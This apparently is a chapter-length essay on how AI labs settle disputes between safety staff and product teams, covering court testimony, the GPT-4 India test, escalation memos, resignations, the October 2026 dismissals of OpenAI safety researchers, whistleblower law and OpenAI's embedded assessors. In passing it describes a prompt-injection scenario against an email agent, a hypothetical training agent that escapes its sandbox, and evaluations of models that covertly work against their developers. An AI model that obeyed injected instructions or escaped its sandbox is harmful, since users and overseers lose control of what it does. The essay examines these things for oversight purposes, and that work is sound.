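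An arbiter like this is quick and knows the people involved, but the arbiter's decisions hold only while the chief executive backs them. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) describes a video deposition of Murati shown at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. Lawyers asked her whether Altman had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another, and she answered yes to both.

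Murati also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the company's deployment safety board. She said this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

She gave this evidence under oath, but she now runs a rival AI company. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Elon Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That outcome doesn't settle whether she was right, because the claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission. The judge had told lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

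Whoever is right, a manager who hears that the lawyers have approved an exemption should send them one email asking them to confirm it in writing.

### GPT-4 in India

The deployment safety board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor. According to a 2023 Microsoft document, the two companies established the board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in other products.

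In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. That winter, according to the summary, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

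The release came up again around the trial. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified about concerns that Altman wasn't forthcoming enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. The Piedmont Exedra reported that she also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the company.

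The evidence that Microsoft went ahead without approval is fairly good, though secondhand. Murati's testimony doesn't confirm it, because she described something Altman told her, not what Microsoft did. The evidence about why it happened is much weaker. Hagey's account, as summarized, calls it a test, while the report on the trial calls it a deployment. Someone at Microsoft may have thought a test in one country didn't count as a release. A lab can remove that ambiguity by requiring a review before anyone outside the company uses a model.

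Microsoft also wrote in 2023 that it had put GPT-4 through the joint review. Both accounts could be true if the review finished after the Indian test but before the public launch.

The joint board could review only the models that somebody brought to it, and OpenAI's directors couldn't reverse a decision they hadn't heard about. A monthly list of every model in use outside the company, with the date of each approval, would have shown the directors that the model in use in India had no approval date.

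### Who has to prove what

The outcome of many disputes depends on which side wins when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a lab plans to launch an email agent on September 1. The safety team worries that a stranger could send a message with hidden instructions that make the agent forward private files. The safety and product teams agree that the agent is safe enough if fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed. Testers try 300 attacks, and 3 succeed.

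That is exactly 1%, but after only 300 tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9% (a 95% confidence interval). Safety staff can't prove that the agent is dangerous, and product staff can't prove that it is safe, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The agent launches if the burden is on safety staff and stays in the lab if it is on product staff.

The default also affects who wants more evidence. At 100 attacks a day, another 1,700 would take 17 days. If 10 of the 2,000 total attacks succeeded, the plausible range would narrow to between 0.2% and 0.9%, and the product team would have proved its case. A product head will look for extra testers right away if they have to prove safety, but has no reason to if they only have to wait for September 1.

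Product staff usually have more money and control the schedule, which is a good argument for making them prove safety. But nobody can prove that an agent will never fail, and without an agreed standard like the 1% limit, a safety team could keep asking for one more test. Making safety staff prove danger is reasonable for the hundreds of small changes a lab ships each year, because most are harmless and engineers can undo them within an hour. Product staff should have to prove safety when harm would be severe or permanent. This applies to the email agent, because the lab can withdraw the agent but can't get the files back.

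OpenAI has sometimes put the burden of proof on the people who want to launch a model and sometimes on those who object. If a model has "High" capability in a dangerous field, the people who want to launch it have to show that the safeguards work, but somebody first has to establish that the model has reached that level. With the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the testers who thought the model felt off had to make the case against launching it.

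### Choosing a settlement

An executive who hears the case of the email agent has more choices than launching it or not. Suppose each day without the agent costs $200,000 in sales, and an agent that fails the 1% limit would cause $20 million in losses before anyone noticed. The executive has four options:

- Overrule the safety team and launch on September 1.
- Add a filter, which takes 5 days and prevents two thirds of the losses.
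- Release a limited version for 17 days while the tests continue. It drafts emails but leaves users to send them, which costs $100,000 a day in sales and prevents 95% of the losses.
- Delay the launch for 17 days to finish the tests.

The safety lead thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent fails the limit, and the product head thinks it is 5%. The table adds the lost sales to the average losses from attacks and assumes that the extra tests would catch a bad agent.

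| Settlement | Average cost if the safety lead is right | Average cost if the product head is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrule the safety team | $6.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Add a filter | $3.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Limited release | $2.0 million | $1.8 million |
| Delay | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |

An executive who can't tell whether the safety lead or the product head is right should choose the limited release. It is the cheapest option by the safety lead's estimate, and it costs only about $800,000 more than a full launch by the product head's. Overruling the safety team would cost $4 million more than the limited release if the safety lead turned out to be right.

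A different settlement would be better in cases with different numbers, and each settlement can go wrong in practice. A limited release needs an end date, because it tends to grow as the product team adds users a few at a time without anyone making a new decision. Somebody has to test a safeguard, because it may exist mainly so that the executive can say the company added one. A delay without a list of work to finish only postpones the dispute. OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice before shelving it.

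Executives are sometimes right to overrule the safety team, for instance when the possible harm is small and easy to reverse. Overruling it goes badly when nobody can say afterwards what the executive decided or why, as with Mark Zuckerberg's reported rejection of parental controls for Meta's chatbots.

### Appeals by many employees

A company can't settle some disputes internally, because its chief executive believes that slowing down alone would only help rivals. In July 2026, employees of several labs raised this problem with the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon reached 1,171. Korbak and colleagues put the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394, which would be about a third of the total.

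The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI might soon automate AI research, and that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down by themselves.

Dario Amodei signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, so it wasn't a protest by safety staff against their bosses. Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter.

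ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the signatories' request, which was for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Some did want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms for slowing down before the government got involved.

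The mild wording probably helped attract so many signatures, including from executives. It also let a chief executive sign and still launch the next model on schedule. The OpenAI employees who threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal in 2023 were much more specific, so the directors knew exactly what they had to do and what would happen if they refused.

A week after the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for US regulation:

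1. Temporarily ban companies from improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally.
2. Require each company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work, and to publish nearly all the code and results of that safety work.
3. Let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
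4. Set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, and have outside assessors judge whether each company stays below it.

The limit on risk would put the burden of proof on the company, which would need a strong safety case to keep advancing. Lifland and colleagues consider it the best of the four proposals if the government does it well, but the one that needs the most preparation. They had spent less than a week or so on the proposals and called them tentative. A legal minimum for safety compute would also settle a dispute that safety teams now have to fight every quarter.

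It is hard to say how much the letter achieved. OpenAI's training pause, the joint safety work by three labs and the White House accord all followed by the end of September. But the Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month as the letter, and OpenAI gave the break-in as a reason for its pause. The accord was also not the international effort the signatories had asked for.

### What to put in an escalation memo

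An executive may have ten minutes for a dispute that the teams have argued about for weeks. A useful memo fits on a page and contains:

- the decision that the writer wants, and the name of the person who can make it
- the deadline, and what will happen if nobody decides by then
- the evidence, including its main weakness
- the other side's case, in words that the other side accepts
- the options and their costs
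- the writer's recommendation, and what result would change it

For the email agent, the safety lead might write:

"We are scheduled to launch the email agent on September 1. In our tests, 3 of 300 attacks succeeded, which is too few tests to tell whether the agent meets the 1% limit. I think there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, and the product head thinks 5%. A delay would cost $3.4 million in sales. I recommend releasing only the drafting version, which would cost half as much, while we run 1,700 more attacks. If no more than 10 of the 2,000 succeed, I will support the full launch. The chief executive needs to decide by August 25, or the full version will launch as scheduled."

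The last sentence matters because it tells the chief executive that doing nothing is also a choice.

Escalations often fail because nobody has named the person who decides. Six managers discuss the agent, each assumes another will decide, and the launch goes ahead because it was already on the calendar. Copying everyone on the memo makes this worse. The safety lead should address the memo to one person and tell their own manager before sending it, so the manager doesn't first hear of the dispute from the chief executive.

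Without a deadline for a decision, the side that benefits from the default can win by waiting. If the chief executive postpones the meeting from August 20 to August 27 and then to September 3, the product head wins without anyone ruling against the safety team.

The rules may also be unclear, especially in an emergency. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had fired the researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

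The step most often skipped is probably writing down the reasons. An executive who says only "we're launching" leaves the safety lead guessing whether the evidence was too weak, the delay too expensive or the argument badly timed. Three sentences would be enough: "I am launching the full version because the new filter stopped all three attacks that had succeeded before. I accept that other attacks may get through. If customers report more than two leaks in the first week, we will go back to the drafting version." The safety lead may still disagree, but knows why the executive chose to launch and what would reverse the decision.

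## When safety staff dissent, leave or are dismissed

A safety lead overruled by the chief executive can keep arguing inside the lab or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman called the first choice "voice" and the second "exit" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Voice covers any attempt to change an organization from within, such as writing an escalation memo.

Safety staff's objections carry more weight when the staff might resign. Suppose the head of evaluations at the lab with the shopping agent asks for the 20-day fraud test, which would cost $8 million. If her resignation would cost the lab $5 million in delays and recruitment, the lab would rather lose her than run the test. If two colleagues would leave with her and the loss would be $12 million, it should run the test. But the chief executive has to believe the threat, and a lead who makes it every quarter will soon have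 to resign or back down.

A staff member who resigns also loses her say in later decisions. If her objections usually change 3 of the lab's 12 launches a year, leaving over one launch means giving up the chance to change about three a year. Resigning makes sense only if the publicity or the loss of her skills changes more than she could have by staying.

Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organization can lose its best critics just as it gets worse. After Jan Leike resigned, for example, OpenAI disbanded the team he had led, which left no separate team to press for the compute the company had promised.

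Hirschman also pointed out that when an organization's output affects everybody, it still affects the people who leave. A researcher who quits a lab still has to live with what the lab builds, which is a reason to stay and argue. The danger is that colleagues come to treat someone who stays as the official dissenter, whose objections they expect and discount. Hirschman saw this happen to US officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign.

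It is hard to tell from the outcomes how much a departure achieved. OpenAI expanded advertising after Zoë Hitzig resigned over it, but shelved adult mode after dismissing Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed it. Money and investors' doubts probably mattered more than the departures in both cases.

### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on February 9, 2026, in a letter that Business Today (2026) called cryptic. He wrote that humanity seemed to be approaching "a threshold where our wisdom must grow". Tech Brew reported that he cited "interconnected crises" beyond AI and constant pressure to "set aside what matters most", and that he planned to study poetry.

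Sharma's letter didn't identify a decision that Anthropic should have made differently, so even a manager who agreed with it wouldn't have known what to change. Sharma may only have wanted to explain a personal choice.

The resignation that reached the most people was that of Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the post's views at more than 115 million. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

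On October 5, Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council. Stan (2026) reports in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* that Coxon described labs that move fast and fix things later, where AI writes most of the code and staff no longer check it very carefully. Coxon thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path.

Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule, though news reports called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead labs to cut corners later. His testimony is therefore mostly an informed forecast, although an auditor could test the claim about unchecked code.

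Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the council under subpoena that he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. He said he sent Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing the document. Turner had objected internally first, and leaving let him describe publicly how that had failed.

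Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that US lawmakers called for new rules after Coxon resigned and went public. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). But Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed many people before Coxon spoke. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the break-in also contributed to Coxon's decision to resign.

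### The agreements OpenAI asked leavers to sign

A resignation draws attention only if the person leaving is free to talk. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking equity worth about $1.7 million, or about 85% of his family's net worth.

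Sam Altman apologized the day after the report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may not have read the clause, but he is responsible for it because he signed the documents. OpenAI soon told former employees that they would keep their equity, and it released them from the promise unless it was mutual.

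Such a clause can deter criticism even if the company never enforces it. A safety lead with $2 million of vested equity can't be sure that the company won't enforce the clause, so criticizing the company means risking that equity. The lead's threat to resign then puts much less pressure on the chief executive.

A duty to protect trade secrets is easier to defend, because it stops former employees from publishing the lab's training methods but still lets them say that they think the lab tests too little.

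### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had pushed for labs to agree on keeping models monitorable. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni worked on the same investigation, and Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

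On October 8 they published their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Each also gave their own account in posts on X.

- **Korbak** said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
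- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. According to Korbak and colleagues, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she said its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages were mixed with hers, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes.

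OpenAI replied on October 9 that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that all three researchers had violated policies more than once. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

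| Point | How well established it is |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI dismissed all three and cited their handling of information | Both sides agree |
| Wang opened a sensitive email meant for an executive | She says so herself, and calls it an accident |
| The three repeatedly broke clear policies | OpenAI's allegation, for which it gave no specifics |
| The dismissals were a pretext | The researchers' allegation, based on what OpenAI told them and what it left out |
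| One of them leaked the story about Astra | They deny it and say they don't know who did |

OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was part of the case, which fits Korbak's account of what he heard. OpenAI's statement doesn't show that Korbak did nothing wrong, since someone whose job is to talk to METR can still share more than the job requires.

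The two sides may also be talking about different rules. OpenAI could have had clear general policies on confidential information while its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation were, as the researchers wrote, still developing. Anyone judging the case would need to see what the researchers sent, what their managers had approved and which rules applied that day. Wang's account is the easiest to check, because email logs and her requests to the IT department should record what happened and when.

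In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had removed anything sensitive from a document about safety and sent it to outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that his safety concerns were the reason for firing him.

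Such dismissals, justified or not, can silence colleagues. The three researchers wrote that if normal conduct could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is". Kokotajlo had already told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

METR declined to comment, and OpenAI said it remained committed to working with outside evaluators. On October 31, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. The letter put political pressure on the company but was not evidence of what the researchers had done.

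### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers, or using contracts to prevent them from reporting. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act limits "catastrophic risk" to certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

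The report must also go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

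The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can report internally or go straight to the authorities, and the employer has to show that any punishment was justified on grounds other than the report. The directive protects people who go public only in limited cases, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law. It would probably do little for someone dismissed by an American company in San Francisco.

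| Dispute | SB 53 | EU rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab tests for 13 days instead of 28, and no rule requires more | Not covered | Not covered |
| The lab skips a weapons test that its published safety framework promises | Probably covered | Covered if this breaches the AI Act |
| The safety team gets 2% of compute and wanted 20% | Not covered | Not covered |
| The lab hides an incident that the law requires it to report | Covered | Covered |
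| An employee posts a general warning on X | Not covered | Rarely covered |

Whistleblower laws don't cover most disputes between safety staff and other teams, because these are disagreements about judgment that involve no lawbreaking. A dispute over a launch date becomes a legal matter only if meeting the date would break a rule. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks on catastrophic risk, so a safety lead who gets a minimum test period written into the framework also gains some protection for reporting a violation of it.

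Coxon would have had trouble using SB 53, because he worked on pretraining and took his warning to the public. Korbak and Balesni are more likely to count as covered employees, but METR isn't among the protected recipients, so they would probably have to show that OpenAI punished them for something they had reported inside the company. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but it wouldn't cover a forecast about superintelligence either.

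Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that US law punishes workers who report to the wrong audience, and that protection should depend on the warning rather than on who receives it. This would help an employee whose managers and regulators ignore a real danger. But some warnings contain dangerous information, such as the method a model used to escape a test, and posting it on X would also give it to attackers. The European approach, which protects public disclosure as a last resort, seems a better compromise.

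Some politicians want to reward whistleblowers as well as protect them. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give them part of the fines that companies pay for breaking the law, ABC News reported. Because the reward would come from fines, an employee who reports that a lab is doing something risky but lawful would get nothing.

### The employer's side

A lab has good reasons to control information. If a secret training method saves it $60 million a year, a rival that learns the method can save as much without paying for the research. Details of how an agent broke out of a test could help criminals or foreign spies. An outside evaluator may need some of those details, but someone at the lab has to decide which to share.

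The rules also have to apply to safety staff. If "I did it for safety" excused any disclosure, an employee with a grudge could use the same excuse. Capabilities researchers would stop telling the safety team about new methods, and the team would find out too late to test them. Raising a safety concern also shouldn't make an employee impossible to dismiss, since the same person may have harassed a colleague or copied files.

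A lab may be unable to defend itself fully in public because its evidence could contain secrets or private information about staff, so OpenAI's silence about details is weak evidence that it has none. Withholding those details from the person accused is harder to justify. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI did not tell him which message allegedly broke a rule, even though this would have revealed little because he already knew what he had sent to METR.

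### What a fair procedure requires

Suppose a safety researcher sends an outside evaluator a file that describes an unreleased training method. The lab can protect itself by suspending the researcher's access on the first day while continuing to pay them. By day 3, it should tell the researcher in writing which file is at issue and which rule they are accused of breaking. The researcher has until day 10 to reply, perhaps with an email in which a manager approved the disclosure. Someone outside the dispute, such as a lawyer who reports to the board's safety committee, decides the case by day 20. For a researcher who earns $1 million a year, 20 days' pay is about $55,000, a much smaller loss to the lab than a wrongful dismissal or the loss of colleagues' trust.

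The penalty should depend on the act, not on the person's team. Someone who opens one email by accident and reports it within minutes should get a warning at most, and the lab should fix the access. The lab may have to dismiss someone who repeatedly and deliberately leaks secrets. Before deciding, the reviewer should check what the lab did when capabilities staff broke the same rule. The lab should also let anyone who leaves keep their vested equity and criticize the company.

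Safety staff should get written approval before sharing anything sensitive, and share only what the recipient needs. A short message such as "I plan to send METR these four logs with the customer names removed. Please confirm by 3 p.m." could save someone's career. Staff should normally raise a danger inside the lab first, unless it is too urgent or the people running the internal channel are part of the problem. If they go public, they should separate what they saw from what they predict, as Coxon did when Axios interviewed him, and disclose any money they stand to gain or lose.

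A lab's written rules on disclosure may not cover what an evaluator needs in an emergency, so the lab should name someone who can approve or refuse a disclosure within two hours. If it later dismisses someone for breaking the rules, it should tell the remaining staff what kind of disclosure broke them, without giving private details, so that they know what they can still tell an evaluator.

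## Checking from the record how disputes are settled

After a dismissal or resignation, outsiders hear one side's account of one dispute. To judge how a lab usually settles disputes, someone has to look at many of them, including the ones nobody complained about. A board member can ask for the internal records, an auditor may see a sample of them, and an outside reader has only what the company, its employees or a court has made public.

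### What to measure

The number of days between the final checkpoint and the release is easy to collect. If the median for major launches falls from 28 days to 9 within a year, the lab has probably cut testing to meet its schedule, though it may just have moved tests into training or released smaller updates. A long gap can mislead too. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its release. The board should also ask when employees first used the model. If they and their agents started on March 1 and testing started on June 1, a 28-day test period protected customers but not the lab's own systems.

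For compute, the board can compare what safety staff requested with what they got. Suppose they asked for 10,000 chip-weeks (a chip-week is one chip used for a week) and received 3,000, or 30%, while the capabilities team received 80% of its request. That is a bad result unless the safety team had padded its request. The next year the discouraged safety team asks for only 3,500 and again receives 3,000, which is 86% of its request but no more compute than before. A list of the experiments that never ran would be more useful than either percentage.

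A list of safety recommendations should record which ones executives accepted, why they refused any others, and whether anyone carried out the accepted ones. Refusals without reasons are a bad sign, and so are accepted recommendations that nobody has started six months later. A high acceptance rate can be misleading, because a lab that accepts 45 of 50 recommendations may have refused the only 5 that would have delayed a launch. Safety staff may also have stopped recommending anything unwelcome.

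If safety staff are promoted at a lower rate than product staff for several years, that is a bad sign, unless the product staff are more experienced. Departures are harder to interpret. If 12 of 60 safety staff (20%) and 30 of 300 product staff (10%) leave in a year, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the safety staff may have left for better pay at a rival. A drop to 5% the next year isn't necessarily good news, because the critics may all have left. The count should include transfers, because a lab could empty a safety team without anyone leaving the company.

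The record of which warnings proved right is probably the most informative and the easiest to misread. The board can check mostly the warnings that executives overruled, because acting on a warning changes the product. A warning of a 10% chance of harm also isn't wrong just because no harm follows. If executives overrule ten such warnings, about one should end in harm. If four do, the staff probably underestimated the danger, since four or more would end in harm only about 1% of the time if the 10% estimate were right.

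Some labs already keep records that a director could ask for. OpenAI introduced an anonymous reporting line for employees, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and may share certain issues with the board's Audit Committee. A director could ask how many reports concerned safety and how each ended. But the staff who handle these reports look for breaches of law or policy, so a disagreement about whether 13 days of testing is enough might never reach the committee.

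### A record of ten disputes

Suppose the lab with the shopping agent recorded ten disputes last year. The possible loss is the safety team's estimate of the damage if its worry was justified.

| Dispute | Possible loss | Who prevailed | What happened afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter filter for insults | $1 million | Safety | It blocked harmless jokes, and the lab loosened it |
| Warning on medical answers | $2 million | Safety | No visible effect |
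| Limit on new accounts | $3 million | Safety | It stopped a wave of spam |
| Shorter memory for teenagers' chats | $4 million | Safety | Unknown |
| Three-day delay for a photo tool | $5 million | Safety | Testers found nothing |
| Less praise in chats | $10 million | Safety | Fewer complaints |
| Consent check for voice cloning | $15 million | Safety | It stopped 200 attempted frauds |
| Delay for the email agent | $20 million | Product | No known leaks |
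| Fraud test for the shopping agent | $400 million | Product | Thieves took $30 million |
| No internet access for agents in training | $500 million | Capabilities | One agent escaped but did no damage |

Safety staff won 7 of the 10 disputes, so the company could truthfully report a 70% win rate for them. But those seven disputes accounted for $40 million of the $960 million in possible losses, or about 4%. Safety staff lost every dispute with $20 million or more at stake. A lab with the opposite results would report a win rate of only 30%, but would probably be safer.

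The product head may object that the safety team exaggerated the two largest figures. Even if both were ten times too high, the safety staff's share would rise only to 27%.

Outcomes also matter, because safety staff aren't always right. They were too strict about insults. Nothing seems to have gone wrong with the email agent, but that is only mild evidence that the executive was right to launch it, because the safety lead had put the chance of a problem at 30% and so would also have expected a year without one.

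A reviewer should judge the decision to skip the shopping agent's test by what people knew at the time, not by the later thefts from its users. The safety team estimated that the test would on average prevent losses of more than twice its cost, so skipping it was a bad decision for the public even before the thefts. A board member should probably ask about the escaped agent first, even though it caused no losses, because the lab can still cut off internet access before another agent escapes.

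The table includes only disputes that somebody wrote down. To look for others, the board could pick 20 launches at random and ask one safety employee and one product employee from each whether they had seriously disagreed about anything.

### What outsiders get to see

Outside readers have to piece disputes together from leaks, former employees, court documents and company posts.

People often leak because they have lost an argument or still hope to win one. The anonymous accounts of GPT-4o's rushed tests are valuable because they came from people close to the events, but readers can't tell what the sources left out. Having several sources helps only partly. The six people who described the Superalignment team's shortage of compute were all familiar with that team's work, and someone who had to find chips for every team might have described the shortage differently.

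Named former employees can describe meetings they attended, and they risk their reputations if they invent things. But people who are content with how their lab handles safety seldom resign and write essays about it. Some former employees also work for a rival, as Mira Murati did when she testified about Sam Altman. Silence from former employees is hard to interpret too, because people who left OpenAI before May 2024 could reasonably fear losing their equity if they criticized the company.

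Lawsuits reveal sworn testimony and emails written before anyone knew how a dispute would end. But lawyers choose the documents that help their side. Meta made this complaint about New Mexico's filing. Most disputes never lead to a lawsuit, and staff who expect one may settle delicate questions by phone rather than in writing.

A company has the fullest records and can publish exact dates and test results. It also decides what to omit, and it has good reason to wait to publish until it can announce a fix. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was unusually detailed, but the description of the Slack channel about sycophancy came from employees who spoke to the New York Times months later.

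These sources rarely include disputes that staff settle quietly. Suppose a lab has 100 disputes a year and safety staff are satisfied with the outcome of 80. If 1 in 100 of those 80 becomes public, and 1 in 5 of the other 20, outsiders will hear of about five disputes. Safety staff will have been dissatisfied with the outcome of more than 80% of the disputes outsiders hear about, but only 20% of all disputes. Having few public disputes doesn't prove that a lab handles them well, though, because its safety staff may have given up objecting. Much more has come out about OpenAI than about xAI, but that doesn't show that OpenAI handles disputes worse.

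### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders who work inside a lab could correct some of these biases. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The company announced a pilot with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organization | What it will examine | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff |
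| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | Checkpoints and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect behavior such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |

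Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he thought that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce staff can read models' raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers the compute but does not pay Transluce, and it must approve the staff who take part.

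If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. Transluce has editorial control of its report, so OpenAI can't rewrite its conclusions. However, OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will get the full version, so directors on the committee should read that rather than the public report.

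#### Whether they can see internal disagreements

The four organizations assessing OpenAI mostly can't check from the record how it settles disputes. None of them has set out to study this, and they will learn about disputes mainly by accident. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees.

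Apollo Research may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that safety staff asked to stop a training run and an executive refused. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which is difficult without access to Slack. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what was left out.

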